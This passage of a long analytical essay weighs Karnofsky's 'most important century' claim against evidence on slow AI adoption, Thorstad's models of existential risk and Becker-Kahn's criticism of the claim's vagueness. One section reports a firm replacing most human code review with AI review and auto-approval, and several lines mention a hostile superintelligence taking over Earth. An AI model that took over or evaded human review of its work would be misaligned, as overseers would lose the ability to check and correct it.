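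The two sides may therefore disagree less about the size of the change than about who is in control after it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power over one's surroundings matters more than intelligence, and that people have always gained power by using tools. They expect few real tasks to resemble chess, where a person can add little to a computer's play. They think that in most work, AI alone will not be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. If this claim is false, slow adoption is not very reassuring, because people could also hand over control slowly.

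### Why each stage takes time

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay divides the path from a new method to its effects on society into four stages. Invention produces AI methods such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require new laws, new social norms and different kinds of firms. Narayanan gives an example from software in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank. Language models led to AI code editors, individuals have begun to make simple apps with these editors, and extreme personalisation may follow.

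Safety concerns slow innovation wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models are hard to test. Epic, a health-software company, offered hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already knew about.

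Learning by use also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That took more than two decades because developers could safely expand the driving only a little each round. Organisations also know a great deal that nobody has written down, so AI developers may have to repeat the learning in every industry and, for complex tasks, in every firm.

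Users have to learn too. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

Reorganising work is the slowest part of adopting a new technology. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who electrified gained little at first. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and hiring and training them differently. Nobody could have planned these changes, and firms found them by experiment.

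Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might one day improve its own methods without limit, but argue that most of the obstacles to its spread lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The trading firm Citadel Securities made a similar argument to investors, according to the blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). It argued that businesses will not necessarily adopt a technology at an ever faster rate just because the technology speeds up its own development.

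A forty-year delay would still leave the change within this century. Counted from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, it would end in 2062. Even if AI that can do all the work of research arrived only in 2060, the year by which Karnofsky gave it even odds in 2021, the same delay would end in 2100. Slow spread would push the main effects into a later century only if such AI also arrived late. It is a stronger objection to the idea that one generation will make the decision, because people could correct early mistakes as the technology spread.

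Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could spread faster than electricity did, since it runs on computers and networks that firms already own. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. In the version on the forum LessWrong, oliviahelens calls it a non sequitur to conclude from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is logically sound, since the history of electricity is evidence about speed and cannot show how far the change will eventually go.

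### What firms report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. At that pace, half of US firms would use AI by about the start of 2030, although new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI. In the earlier period, 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already used it. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the national figure from 18% to 32%.

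Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, an article from The Economist, put the employment-weighted share using AI at only 11% in November 2025, and falling. The Census Bureau was then asking whether firms used AI "in producing goods and services", and a manager might not count drafting emails or writing advertisements. The question's wording probably explains much of the gap between 11% and 32%.

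Other surveys find far more use. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a National Bureau of Economic Research study that questioned executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners who had completed the bank's training programme and are probably keener on new tools than most.

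| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI | How much it has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | 57% of users have it in three or fewer functions |
| @IT | Executives in four countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | 89% of firms saw no effect on productivity over three years |
| The Tribune | 2,473 US small-business owners, August 2026 | 86% | 15% have fully integrated it into core operations |

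These surveys give different figures for how many firms use AI, but all of them show that AI use is much more widespread than the changes resulting from it. The Tribune reports that 93% of the small-business owners using AI saw a positive effect on their business, but 84% said it had not changed their workforce.

Executives in the four-country survey do not expect this to change quickly. On average, they forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over 2026 to 2028, or less than half a percent a year, and 60% expected no effect. The executives know their own businesses well but have no special insight into what AI will be able to do in 2028.

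### Faster tasks, slower checks

AI's effect on single tasks is much larger than its estimated effect across whole firms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which AI raised marketing output by half, software developers' productivity by 26%, and customer-support staff's productivity by 14% to 15%, with smaller gains where work requires deeper reasoning. The executives in the four-country survey estimated that AI had raised sales per employee by only 0.29% over three years.

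Research on software shows that some of the gain from using AI to write code is lost because writing code is only one step in making a product. Someone must still decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked pull requests at one company with a "2x mandate" for AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally checks before it goes in. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, and their number rose to 3.1 times the level of early 2025. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to acceptance.

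This looks like a clear case of the human limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but the company got around them by relying less on human review. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company later began approving some changes automatically.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will restrain this kind of behaviour, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. A study by He and colleagues found little sign of such a penalty. Changes that undid earlier work grew more slowly than changes overall, by a factor of 1.4 per developer compared with 1.8. The sample is small, covering one company for little more than a year, and some faults take longer to appear. The study does show that a firm under pressure may remove a safeguard rather than wait for it.

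### Consumers and the AI companies' revenue

Individuals have adopted AI much faster than firms have. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of people in the United States said in May 2026 that they used generative AI. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix.

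Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison of ChatGPT's early growth with that of Instagram and Netflix. Instagram needed users' friends to join before it became useful, and Netflix charged a subscription and began with few titles. ChatGPT's growth also slowed once curious people had tried it, and it apparently took another year to get from 100 million users to 200 million. They prefer to measure adoption by hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Grubler et al. (2016) make a similar complaint about research on energy, where writers compare quick, mostly incremental changes with the decades or centuries that whole energy systems took to change. Comparing an app's user numbers with the rebuilding of a nation's factories has the same problem.

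Revenue is stronger evidence of rapid adoption, because customers do not keep paying for something out of curiosity. Epoch AI reports that the major AI companies' combined annualised revenue grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, and Mint put total AI revenue at about $50 billion a year in November 2025.

That $50 billion was less than 0.05% of world output, and the same article cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI companies will need about $650 billion a year to justify their planned spending to 2030. Revenue also measures what customers pay, which is little evidence of whether they have reorganised their work. It is good evidence that firms find AI useful, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim otherwise.

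### AI inside the companies that build it

Karnofsky's argument requires AI to speed up research, above all research on AI and on the chips that run it. It does not require hospitals or insurers to adopt AI quickly. A few companies do most of the research on AI and chips. They understand the technology better than any customer, need nobody's permission to use it on their own code, and gain a great deal from being first. A survey in which most firms report no effect on productivity is therefore weak evidence of whether progress inside these companies is speeding up.

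There is little public evidence about how much AI developers use AI in their own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. It detected no pull requests written with AI in early 2024, but detected AI in 17% by the end of the study. The true share must be higher, because AI can write code without leaving a trace, and the most valuable code is rarely public. Human reviewers looked at a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes. The gap was typically 8 percentage points, but it disappears when the study weights its results by contributor.

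Narayanan and Kapoor answer that faster invention would not change much, since the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use. This is plausible for medicines, which need trials on people, and for economic policy, which nobody can test quickly. It is less plausible for AI systems that are dangerous before anyone sells them, or for a company that becomes powerful through what it builds for itself. AI companies also use AI in their own development work, and the slow habits of other industries do little to restrain that use. In a footnote to their *guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

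### What the lessons of history can support

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes of this kind are mostly about history and only partly about technology. They call people who expect AI to remake society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are hardly worth making.

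The camps disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast, and whether new ideas will outpace the bottlenecks that hold progress back. Growth will accelerate out of control if ideas outpace the bottlenecks, stagnate if the bottlenecks outpace ideas, and stay roughly steady if the two keep pace. No experiment can settle which of these will happen.

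Both camps have made bad forecasts by fitting curves to the past. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a leading skeptic, fitted the usual S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected use to level off at about 72%. In the United States, internet use is now about 92% and still rising.

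Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have more to prove, since they must be right on all three questions. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims certainty, but Karnofsky claims a 15% to 30% chance, so he only needs to show that none of his answers is very unlikely.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, so someone could accept gradual change as the median and still give Karnofsky's scenario a 20% chance. They also decline to predict what the world will look like in 2045 or what will follow the advanced AI they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. They argue against expecting sudden change soon, and they leave the second half of the century largely open.

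Slow adoption also doesn't protect anyone from deliberate harm. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan separate their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse. A company must build products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it gains much from AI, but an attacker can skip all of this. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on society's ability to strengthen its defences against attackers in time, and they complain that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. An attack that did permanent damage could make this century decisive even if most firms were still learning to use AI.

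## The view that safeguarding the far future is worth less than claimed

For permanent damage to civilisation to be as bad as Karnofsky's hypothesis requires, civilisation must otherwise have a long and valuable future. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that people who think the present is very dangerous have a reason to doubt that it does. If later centuries are about as dangerous as this one, humanity will not survive many of them, even if it survives this one.

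In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad challenges what he calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value, far more than fighting poverty or disease. Many critics of longtermism attack its ethics, but Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that future people count as much as present people and that the best action is the one with the highest expected value. He then asks what the thesis must assume about how risk will change.

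### Why high risk makes the future less valuable to protect

Thorstad's simplest model comes from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r, of extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

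At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for later centuries, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv.

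Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. The starting level of risk cancels out because a higher risk gives people more danger to remove but shortens the future they are protecting in the same proportion. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century.

The pessimist's case is even weaker if the cut in risk is measured in percentage points, because a one-point cut is worth only 0.05v when the risk is 20%, compared with 0.5v when it is 2%.

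Later centuries could well be better or more populous, so Thorstad also considers cases where the value of a century grows over time. If it grows linearly, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. If it grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread from Earth in all directions, that century is worth a thousand times as much. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

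| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth can make reducing risk enormously valuable, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. Pessimists, who think the risk is high, don't gain much by assuming that people today could reduce risk in every future century at once. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

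### How a short time of perils changes the result

Risk need not stay constant. Suppose it is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a much lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is at most fv. The second term is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future that follows.

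As an example, suppose existential risk is 20% per century during a perilous period and 0.01% per century afterwards, and that we can cut this century's risk by a tenth. If v is the value of one century, the safe future after the period is worth 9,999v. If the period lasts only this century, the cut is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 9,999v, or about 200v. If the period lasts twenty centuries, humanity has only a 1.4% chance of surviving the other nineteen, and the cut is worth about 3v.

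| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad's own figures start with a peril of two centuries and agree with the formula, which also gives the one-century column. (One sentence in his paper attaches the gain of 160 centuries to a later risk of 0.1%, but it belongs to 0.01%.)

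He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can expect a long life afterwards, so she should spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to make her remaining days happy.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the argument, one reader noticed that a short peril also reverses Thorstad's result about pessimism. The main term of the formula rises with the risk per century, r, as long as the peril lasts fewer than 1/r centuries. At Ord's estimate of one in six, that means fewer than six centuries. If the peril lasts one century and later risk is 0.01% per century, cutting the peril's risk by a tenth is worth 20v when that risk is 2% and 200v when it is 20%.

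Karnofsky's argument concerns a case of this kind, in which one dangerous transition is followed by lasting stability. A high estimate of present danger therefore strengthens his argument, provided that the danger ends.

### What might end the danger

Thorstad became somewhat more cautious about the time of perils hypothesis. In the working paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) he called it "probably false", and in *High risk, low reward* he finds the arguments for it inconclusive. He thinks longtermists must explain why risk should fall, since new technology created today's dangers and later technology will be more powerful.

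Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad tests this hope by considering one virtue, unity. If a country with 5% of the world's people joined a world government, it would act for twenty times as many people as before. For India and China, which each have more than 15% of the world's people, the increase would be less than sevenfold. These increases are far smaller than the 2,000-fold reduction needed to lower risk from 20% to 0.01%.

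Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic argument that risk will fall towards zero under suitable conditions. As people grow richer, they gain less from each extra bit of consumption and have more to lose by dying, so a society that allocates its resources well will move labour and research into safety. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments that risk will fall, but objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear technologies such as engineered diseases and AI. Safety research can be dangerous too, since anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it. And countries may not allocate resources well, because each would prefer others to pay for safety.

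Space settlement would protect humanity from an asteroid, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes over the next hundred years at only about one in ten thousand. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could escape a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Matthew Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that a widely distributed species is more likely to survive. Forum readers added that colonists would have airlocks, would watch their environment closely and might have early warning of a plague. These are good reasons to expect some protection from disease, but much weaker reasons to expect protection from AI.

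Superintelligent AI is a more promising candidate because it could deal with many dangers at once. On this view, AI is the most dangerous technology of the century but would also make later centuries safe. In Bostrom's version, as Thorstad describes it, a single entity controls civilisation and can manage every existential risk. One forum reader imagined AI police enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, while cheap detection and sterilisation stopped engineered diseases and aligned AI blocked misaligned AI. He thought humanity was more than 50% likely to reach a robust state of this kind.

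Thorstad sets this possibility aside in *High risk, low reward*, saying it raises too many conceptual and empirical questions for one paper. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* he questions an earlier step, arguing that the growth assumptions behind rapidly self-improving AI lack support. Others doubt that even a well-aligned system would keep humane values for millions of years, or could co-operate with AI systems in distant colonies that had developed different values.

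His published case therefore leaves open whether superintelligence could reduce the risk, which is the mechanism that matters most to Karnofsky. It does show how much depends on that mechanism, because wisdom, wealth and space settlement look unlikely to reduce risk far enough or soon enough. Doubts about superintelligence are also reasons to think the danger is somewhat smaller, since Ord attributes most of this century's risk to misaligned AI.

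### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates.

He begins with a calculation by Bostrom, who imagines a billion people living on Earth for another billion years. At a hundred years per life, that is 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would save a hundred million lives in expectation, so even a tiny reduction in risk seems to do immense good.

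Thorstad argues that proponents of safeguarding the far future are wrong to treat cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the next billion years, as something people today can control. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving those ten million centuries, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than pessimists think it is now. Later generations would have to keep it there, and nobody today can make them. If this generation runs a one in ten risk, a hundred thousand later ones would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

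The criticism depends on the time of perils hypothesis being false, a question Thorstad mostly sets aside in this paper. If risk fell almost to zero after this century, cutting this century's risk would be nearly the same as cutting cumulative risk, and Bostrom's calculation would be roughly right.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. But people saved from a plague may soon die in another catastrophe. Thorstad recalculates the cost per year of life saved, first assuming a total risk of 20% per century, and then also assuming that the spending reduces risk only in this century.

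| Estimated biological risk per century | Original cost per life-year | With background risk | With background risk, this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

(Thorstad's table has $5 where this one has $0.50, but the stated inputs give $0.50.) He assumes that the best global health work costs about $100 per life-year. With both corrections, biosecurity costs more than that in every row. However, the result is sensitive to the background risk. If that risk is 1% per century, the same formula gives about $25 to $50 per life-year for the highest estimates of biological danger, even when the benefit covers only this century.

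Thorstad's last objection is that longtermists often estimate how many people Earth or the galaxy could support, then assume that about that many will live. MacAskill's illustration assumes a population of ten billion on Earth for another 500 million years, which gives 50 quadrillion future lives. But demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 and then decline. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project only 20 to 30 billion future births if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. Groups with large families might reverse the decline if their descendants also had many children, but fertility is falling quickly in those groups too.

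Even if people settle space quickly, the number of future people depends heavily on how settlers behave. Christian Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on global health with spending it to prevent extinction over the next thousand years. If people later spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, as he assumes, preventing extinction does more good as long as later risk is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad supposes that settlers stay on each planet for a thousand years before moving on, which lowers the threshold to about 0.145%.

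The demographic argument is much weaker against Karnofsky than against MacAskill's picture of life on Earth, because birth rates would not limit digital people who could copy themselves. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his population estimates and acknowledges that they might come much closer than humans to filling the available space if their makers gave them a desire to expand. A reader who doubts that digital people are possible, or that creating them would be good, has more reason to take the argument seriously.

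### Can a small chance of lasting safety restore the value?

In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Rendall objects that assuming a constant extinction rate leads to absurd conclusions. The *Stern Review*, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If that rate continued, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years, which Rendall finds far too low.

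Rendall distinguishes dangers that persist, such as nuclear war, from dangers that humanity faces only once. He thinks superintelligence may be the second kind. Either it is impossible, or humanity must survive its arrival, after which much of the risk may be over. A benign superintelligence might also permanently remove the other dangers. He puts the chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, but told a reader who asked why that this was just his subjective judgement.

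Even the lower figure makes a large difference. If there is a 5% chance that the peril lasts one century and later risk is 0.01% per century, cutting today's 20% risk by a tenth is worth about 10v, which is a hundred times the result of the simple model.

Some of Thorstad's forum critics argue that if humanity survives for many centuries, its risk was probably low all along. This is a good reason to expect a longer future, but uncertainty about the level of a constant risk does not make reducing it more valuable. Suppose that risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. In either case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v, where v is the value of one century, so the average is also 0.1v. Multiplying the average risk by the average value of survival gives about 50v, but this mistakenly combines the danger of one possible world with the long future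 of the other, an error one reader warned against. The large values require risk to be high now and low later.

Thorstad accepts that even a one in a million chance of a strong time of perils can be enough to make reducing existential risk much more valuable. Suppose a safe period would last a billion years on average, with each century worth as much as this one (v). Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would then be worth about 200,000v. A one in a million chance of that adds 0.2v, which triples the simple model's result from 0.1v to 0.3v. If the later centuries were also a thousand times better, it would add about 200v.

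One of his answers is that critics can combine several objections to longtermism rather than rely on one to defeat it. Suppose its supporters claim that their best projects do 10¹⁵ times as much good as the alternatives. A one in 100,000 credence in the time of perils lowers that to 10¹⁰, and doubts about whether the future will be good, or whether the moral theory is right, lower it further. Combining uncertain objections this way is sound, but critics must justify the size of each reduction and avoid counting the same doubt twice.

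Thorstad also points out that the value of reducing today's risk depends heavily on what happens after the danger passes. Risk might fall and then rise again from time to time as people invent new weapons or choose reckless leaders. Suppose it vanished after this century but returned to 20% for one century in every ten. Cutting today's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 1v rather than 200v.

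Finally, he argues that the hypothesis is unlikely before any evidence is considered, perhaps less likely than one in a million, because few quantities in nature rise sharply, fall almost to zero and then stay there forever. A forum reader replied that the most surprising part is the sharp rise, which pessimists already accept, and that once it has happened, a return to low risk is not much stranger than permanent danger. He later granted that he had overlooked that risk might oscillate.

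Karnofsky can avoid much of this dispute because he offers a mechanism for lasting stability and gives it at least a 25% chance if PASTA arrives this century, far more than one in a million. But he then has to defend that estimate separately.

The case for safeguarding the far future may not require permanent safety. Another forum reader suggested that this century could be worth less than a billionth of a later one, judging by how little of the Sun's energy people now use. If each later century were worth a billion times as much as this one, cutting a constant 20% risk by a tenth would be worth about 80 million times the value of this century, even though humanity would still probably die out within a few centuries. Thorstad had not modelled such a rapid rise in value. He does warn that wealth differs from wellbeing, since someone a million times richer need not be a million times happier.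 The reader's figure therefore depends mainly on how many people, human or digital, would be alive in those later centuries.

### Discounting and the claims of present people

All the calculations so far give a good life in the distant future the same value as one today. Economists often discount future benefits by several per cent a year, partly because the benefits may never arrive. A 20% extinction risk per century has the same effect as a discount rate of about 0.22% a year, so someone who expects that much risk already discounts the far future heavily without claiming that distant people matter less.

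Discounting from impatience alone, or pure time preference, is more controversial. At a rate of 1% a year, a life saved in 500 years would count for less than a hundredth as much as a life saved now. If every year were equally good, the infinite future would count for only as much as about 100 years at today's value. Many philosophers see no reason why a date should matter morally. Harry Lloyd and Andreas Mogensen have explored a more plausible basis for the preference, which is that people may owe special concern to those closest to them.

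But discounting does little to reduce the importance of a transition that comes soon. At a discount rate of 1% a year, harm to people 30 years from now still counts about three-quarters as much as harm today. Someone could therefore reject the argument about billions of years and still care a great deal about AI in 2056.

Other critics hold that adding happy people to the world does not in itself make it better. Parfit, by contrast, thought a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent all the lives that would have followed. If only people alive now count, the difference is the deaths of the remaining 1%, or about 80 million people today, which is an enormous loss but smaller than the one Parfit had in mind.

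Thorstad notes that this kind of neutrality about new lives may succeed as an objection even if the number of possible future people is astronomical, since multiplying that number adds nothing if creating them has no value. The objection does not address some of Karnofsky's concerns. He worries about dystopias as well as extinction, and a person can be neutral about whether later generations exist and still want those who do exist to live well.

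People may also have present duties, such as reparations for past injustice, that come before anything they owe to the far future. Thorstad thinks longtermism has already drawn money away from global health and poverty. *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, presents him as wanting more attention for poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism. Bed nets are a demanding comparison because they save a life for about $5,000 and donors can check much of the evidence.

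### If the transition comes within current lifetimes

Karnofsky estimated in 2021 that transformative AI had an even chance of arriving by 2060, when most people now in their twenties will still be alive. An AI catastrophe could then kill people whose lives matter under every view described above.

Preventing extinction is valuable even if only the people alive today count. A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that all eight billion die saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many with bed nets would cost about $40 million. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, but some AI catastrophes would leave people alive without control of their future. If only a tenth of that risk is a risk that everyone now living will die, cutting the resulting 1% risk by a tenth would save eight million lives in expectation, which would cost about $40 billion with bed nets.

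Those figures are generous in one respect. Many people alive today will have died by 2060, and the others will have fewer years left to lose than the young children whom bed nets mostly protect. It is also much harder to know whether a grant for AI safety has reduced any risk than whether bed nets have saved lives. Still, the estimate assigns no value to future generations. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be cost-effective enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and says that his arguments do little to challenge such work.

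Concern for people alive today would not always lead to the same policy as longtermism. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of those alive. If an AI would either end all these deaths or kill everyone, someone who counted only how many living people were saved would delay it by a year only if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A longtermist who expected a vast future would accept the same delay for a far smaller cut in risk.

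Concern for the living also can't easily justify calling this century the most important. A nuclear war in the 1980s could have killed most of the people then alive. If only the people alive at the time count, a plague that threatened ten billion people in 2200 would matter more than an AI system that posed the same threat to eight billion today. Ranking the present above both the 1980s and 2200 requires a claim about what the survivors and their descendants would do.

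## What "most important century" means

Ranking the present above the 1980s or 2200 also requires a standard for comparing them. Karnofsky offers two in a supplementary Cold Takes post about the meaning of his title. In what can be called the human sense, a century is the most important if it gives humans their best opportunity to influence a large future in which people as we know them have disappeared or become a small minority. In the galactic sense, it is the most important if values become fixed during it and then shape civilisations across the galaxy for billions of years.

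In the human sense, which century is most important depends on the species. Karnofsky suggests that the most important century for chimpanzees may lie in the past, when humans began to emerge, and that whatever comes after humans may have its own most important century. The galactic sense covers all intelligent life, so it does not vary by species.

"Most important" could also mean pivotal, so that events during the century change the whole future whether or not anyone could have steered them. Influentialness in MacAskill's sense also depends on what people know and can do.

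### One act judged by each standard

Suppose a hunter-gatherer 60,000 years ago leads her band across a river instead of turning back, with no idea that anything depends on her choice. Because of it, a different group, with different customs, becomes the ancestors of everyone alive today.

Her century was pivotal, but it was not the most important in the human sense, because humans remained the main force in the world and she could not have aimed at the result. Nor was it the most important in the galactic sense, because every later generation could still change course.

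Suppose an engineer in 2050 chooses a default setting for an AI system. Nobody realises that the system will take over research, or that the setting will determine the values of a civilisation that fills the galaxy. This century would be pivotal. It would also be the most important in the galactic sense, which requires values to become fixed but doesn't require anyone to choose them. It might not have been humanity's best opportunity, since that depends on whether anyone could have learned in time that the setting mattered.

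| Standard | Hunter-gatherer's century | Engineer's century |
|---|---|---|
| Human sense: best opportunity to shape what follows humans | No | Only if someone could have foreseen the effect |
| Galactic sense: fixes the future of intelligent life | No | Yes |
| Pivotal, whether or not anyone could steer it | Yes | Yes |
| MacAskill's influentialness: expected good per unit spent | Low | Low, unless someone knew what to change |

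Karnofsky gives the galactic sense half the probability of the human one, which suggests he thinks of the galactic sense as the human sense with lock-in added. The engineer's case shows that one sense can also apply without the other, because values could become fixed by accident. The difference matters when deciding what to do. MacAskill observes that a high risk of extinction would be of only historical interest if nobody could reduce it.

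### Becker-Kahn's criticism

In *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's most important century*, Spencer Becker-Kahn argues that the central claim of Karnofsky's series is too vague to test. To compare centuries, a reader needs either a way to estimate how important each one is or a criterion that a century could meet or fail. He finds neither in the series. A critic therefore can't show exactly where the case fails without first defining importance, as MacAskill had to do when he replied to Parfit.

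The word "could" raises a similar problem. Karnofsky's summary claims that this could be the most important century of all time for humanity, but doesn't attach a probability. He gives figures in later posts, including a 15% to 30% chance that the claim is true "in one sense or another". Becker-Kahn thinks this order leaves readers to assume that "could" meant whatever level of confidence they have by the end. The complaint is fair as a point about presentation. Karnofsky does eventually give a separate rough probability for each sense, though these can be no clearer than the senses themselves.

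Becker-Kahn also objects that Karnofsky mixes his definition with his evidence. Karnofsky describes the human sense as the most important century for humanity "due to" a transition after which humans are no longer the main force in events. The words "due to" introduce an argument into the definition. Becker-Kahn compares this to saying that 4 is the most important number because it equals 2 + 2.

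This fault looks repairable if the most important century is defined as the one whose people have the best opportunity to influence what replaces humanity. Karnofsky's predictions about PASTA and digital people would then be evidence that this century meets the definition, and a critic could apply the same test to 1600 or 2200. The definition would still need a unit of measurement and a rule for how much people must know before they count as having an opportunity.

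The most damaging part of the criticism is that readers can agree this may be the most important century while meaning different things by it. One may expect AI to change the economy as much as steam did, another may fear extinction, and a third may expect a permanent dictatorship. If the claim were made exact, some of them would no longer accept it. Becker-Kahn adds that a single reader's idea of importance can shift from one post to the next to suit the argument at hand.

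Karnofsky's own examples shift in this way. Chimpanzees had no opportunity to shape the emergence of humans. If humans emerged in a single century, that century was important for chimpanzees because it decided their fate. That makes it pivotal, yet Karnofsky uses it to illustrate a sense of "most important" that depends on opportunity.

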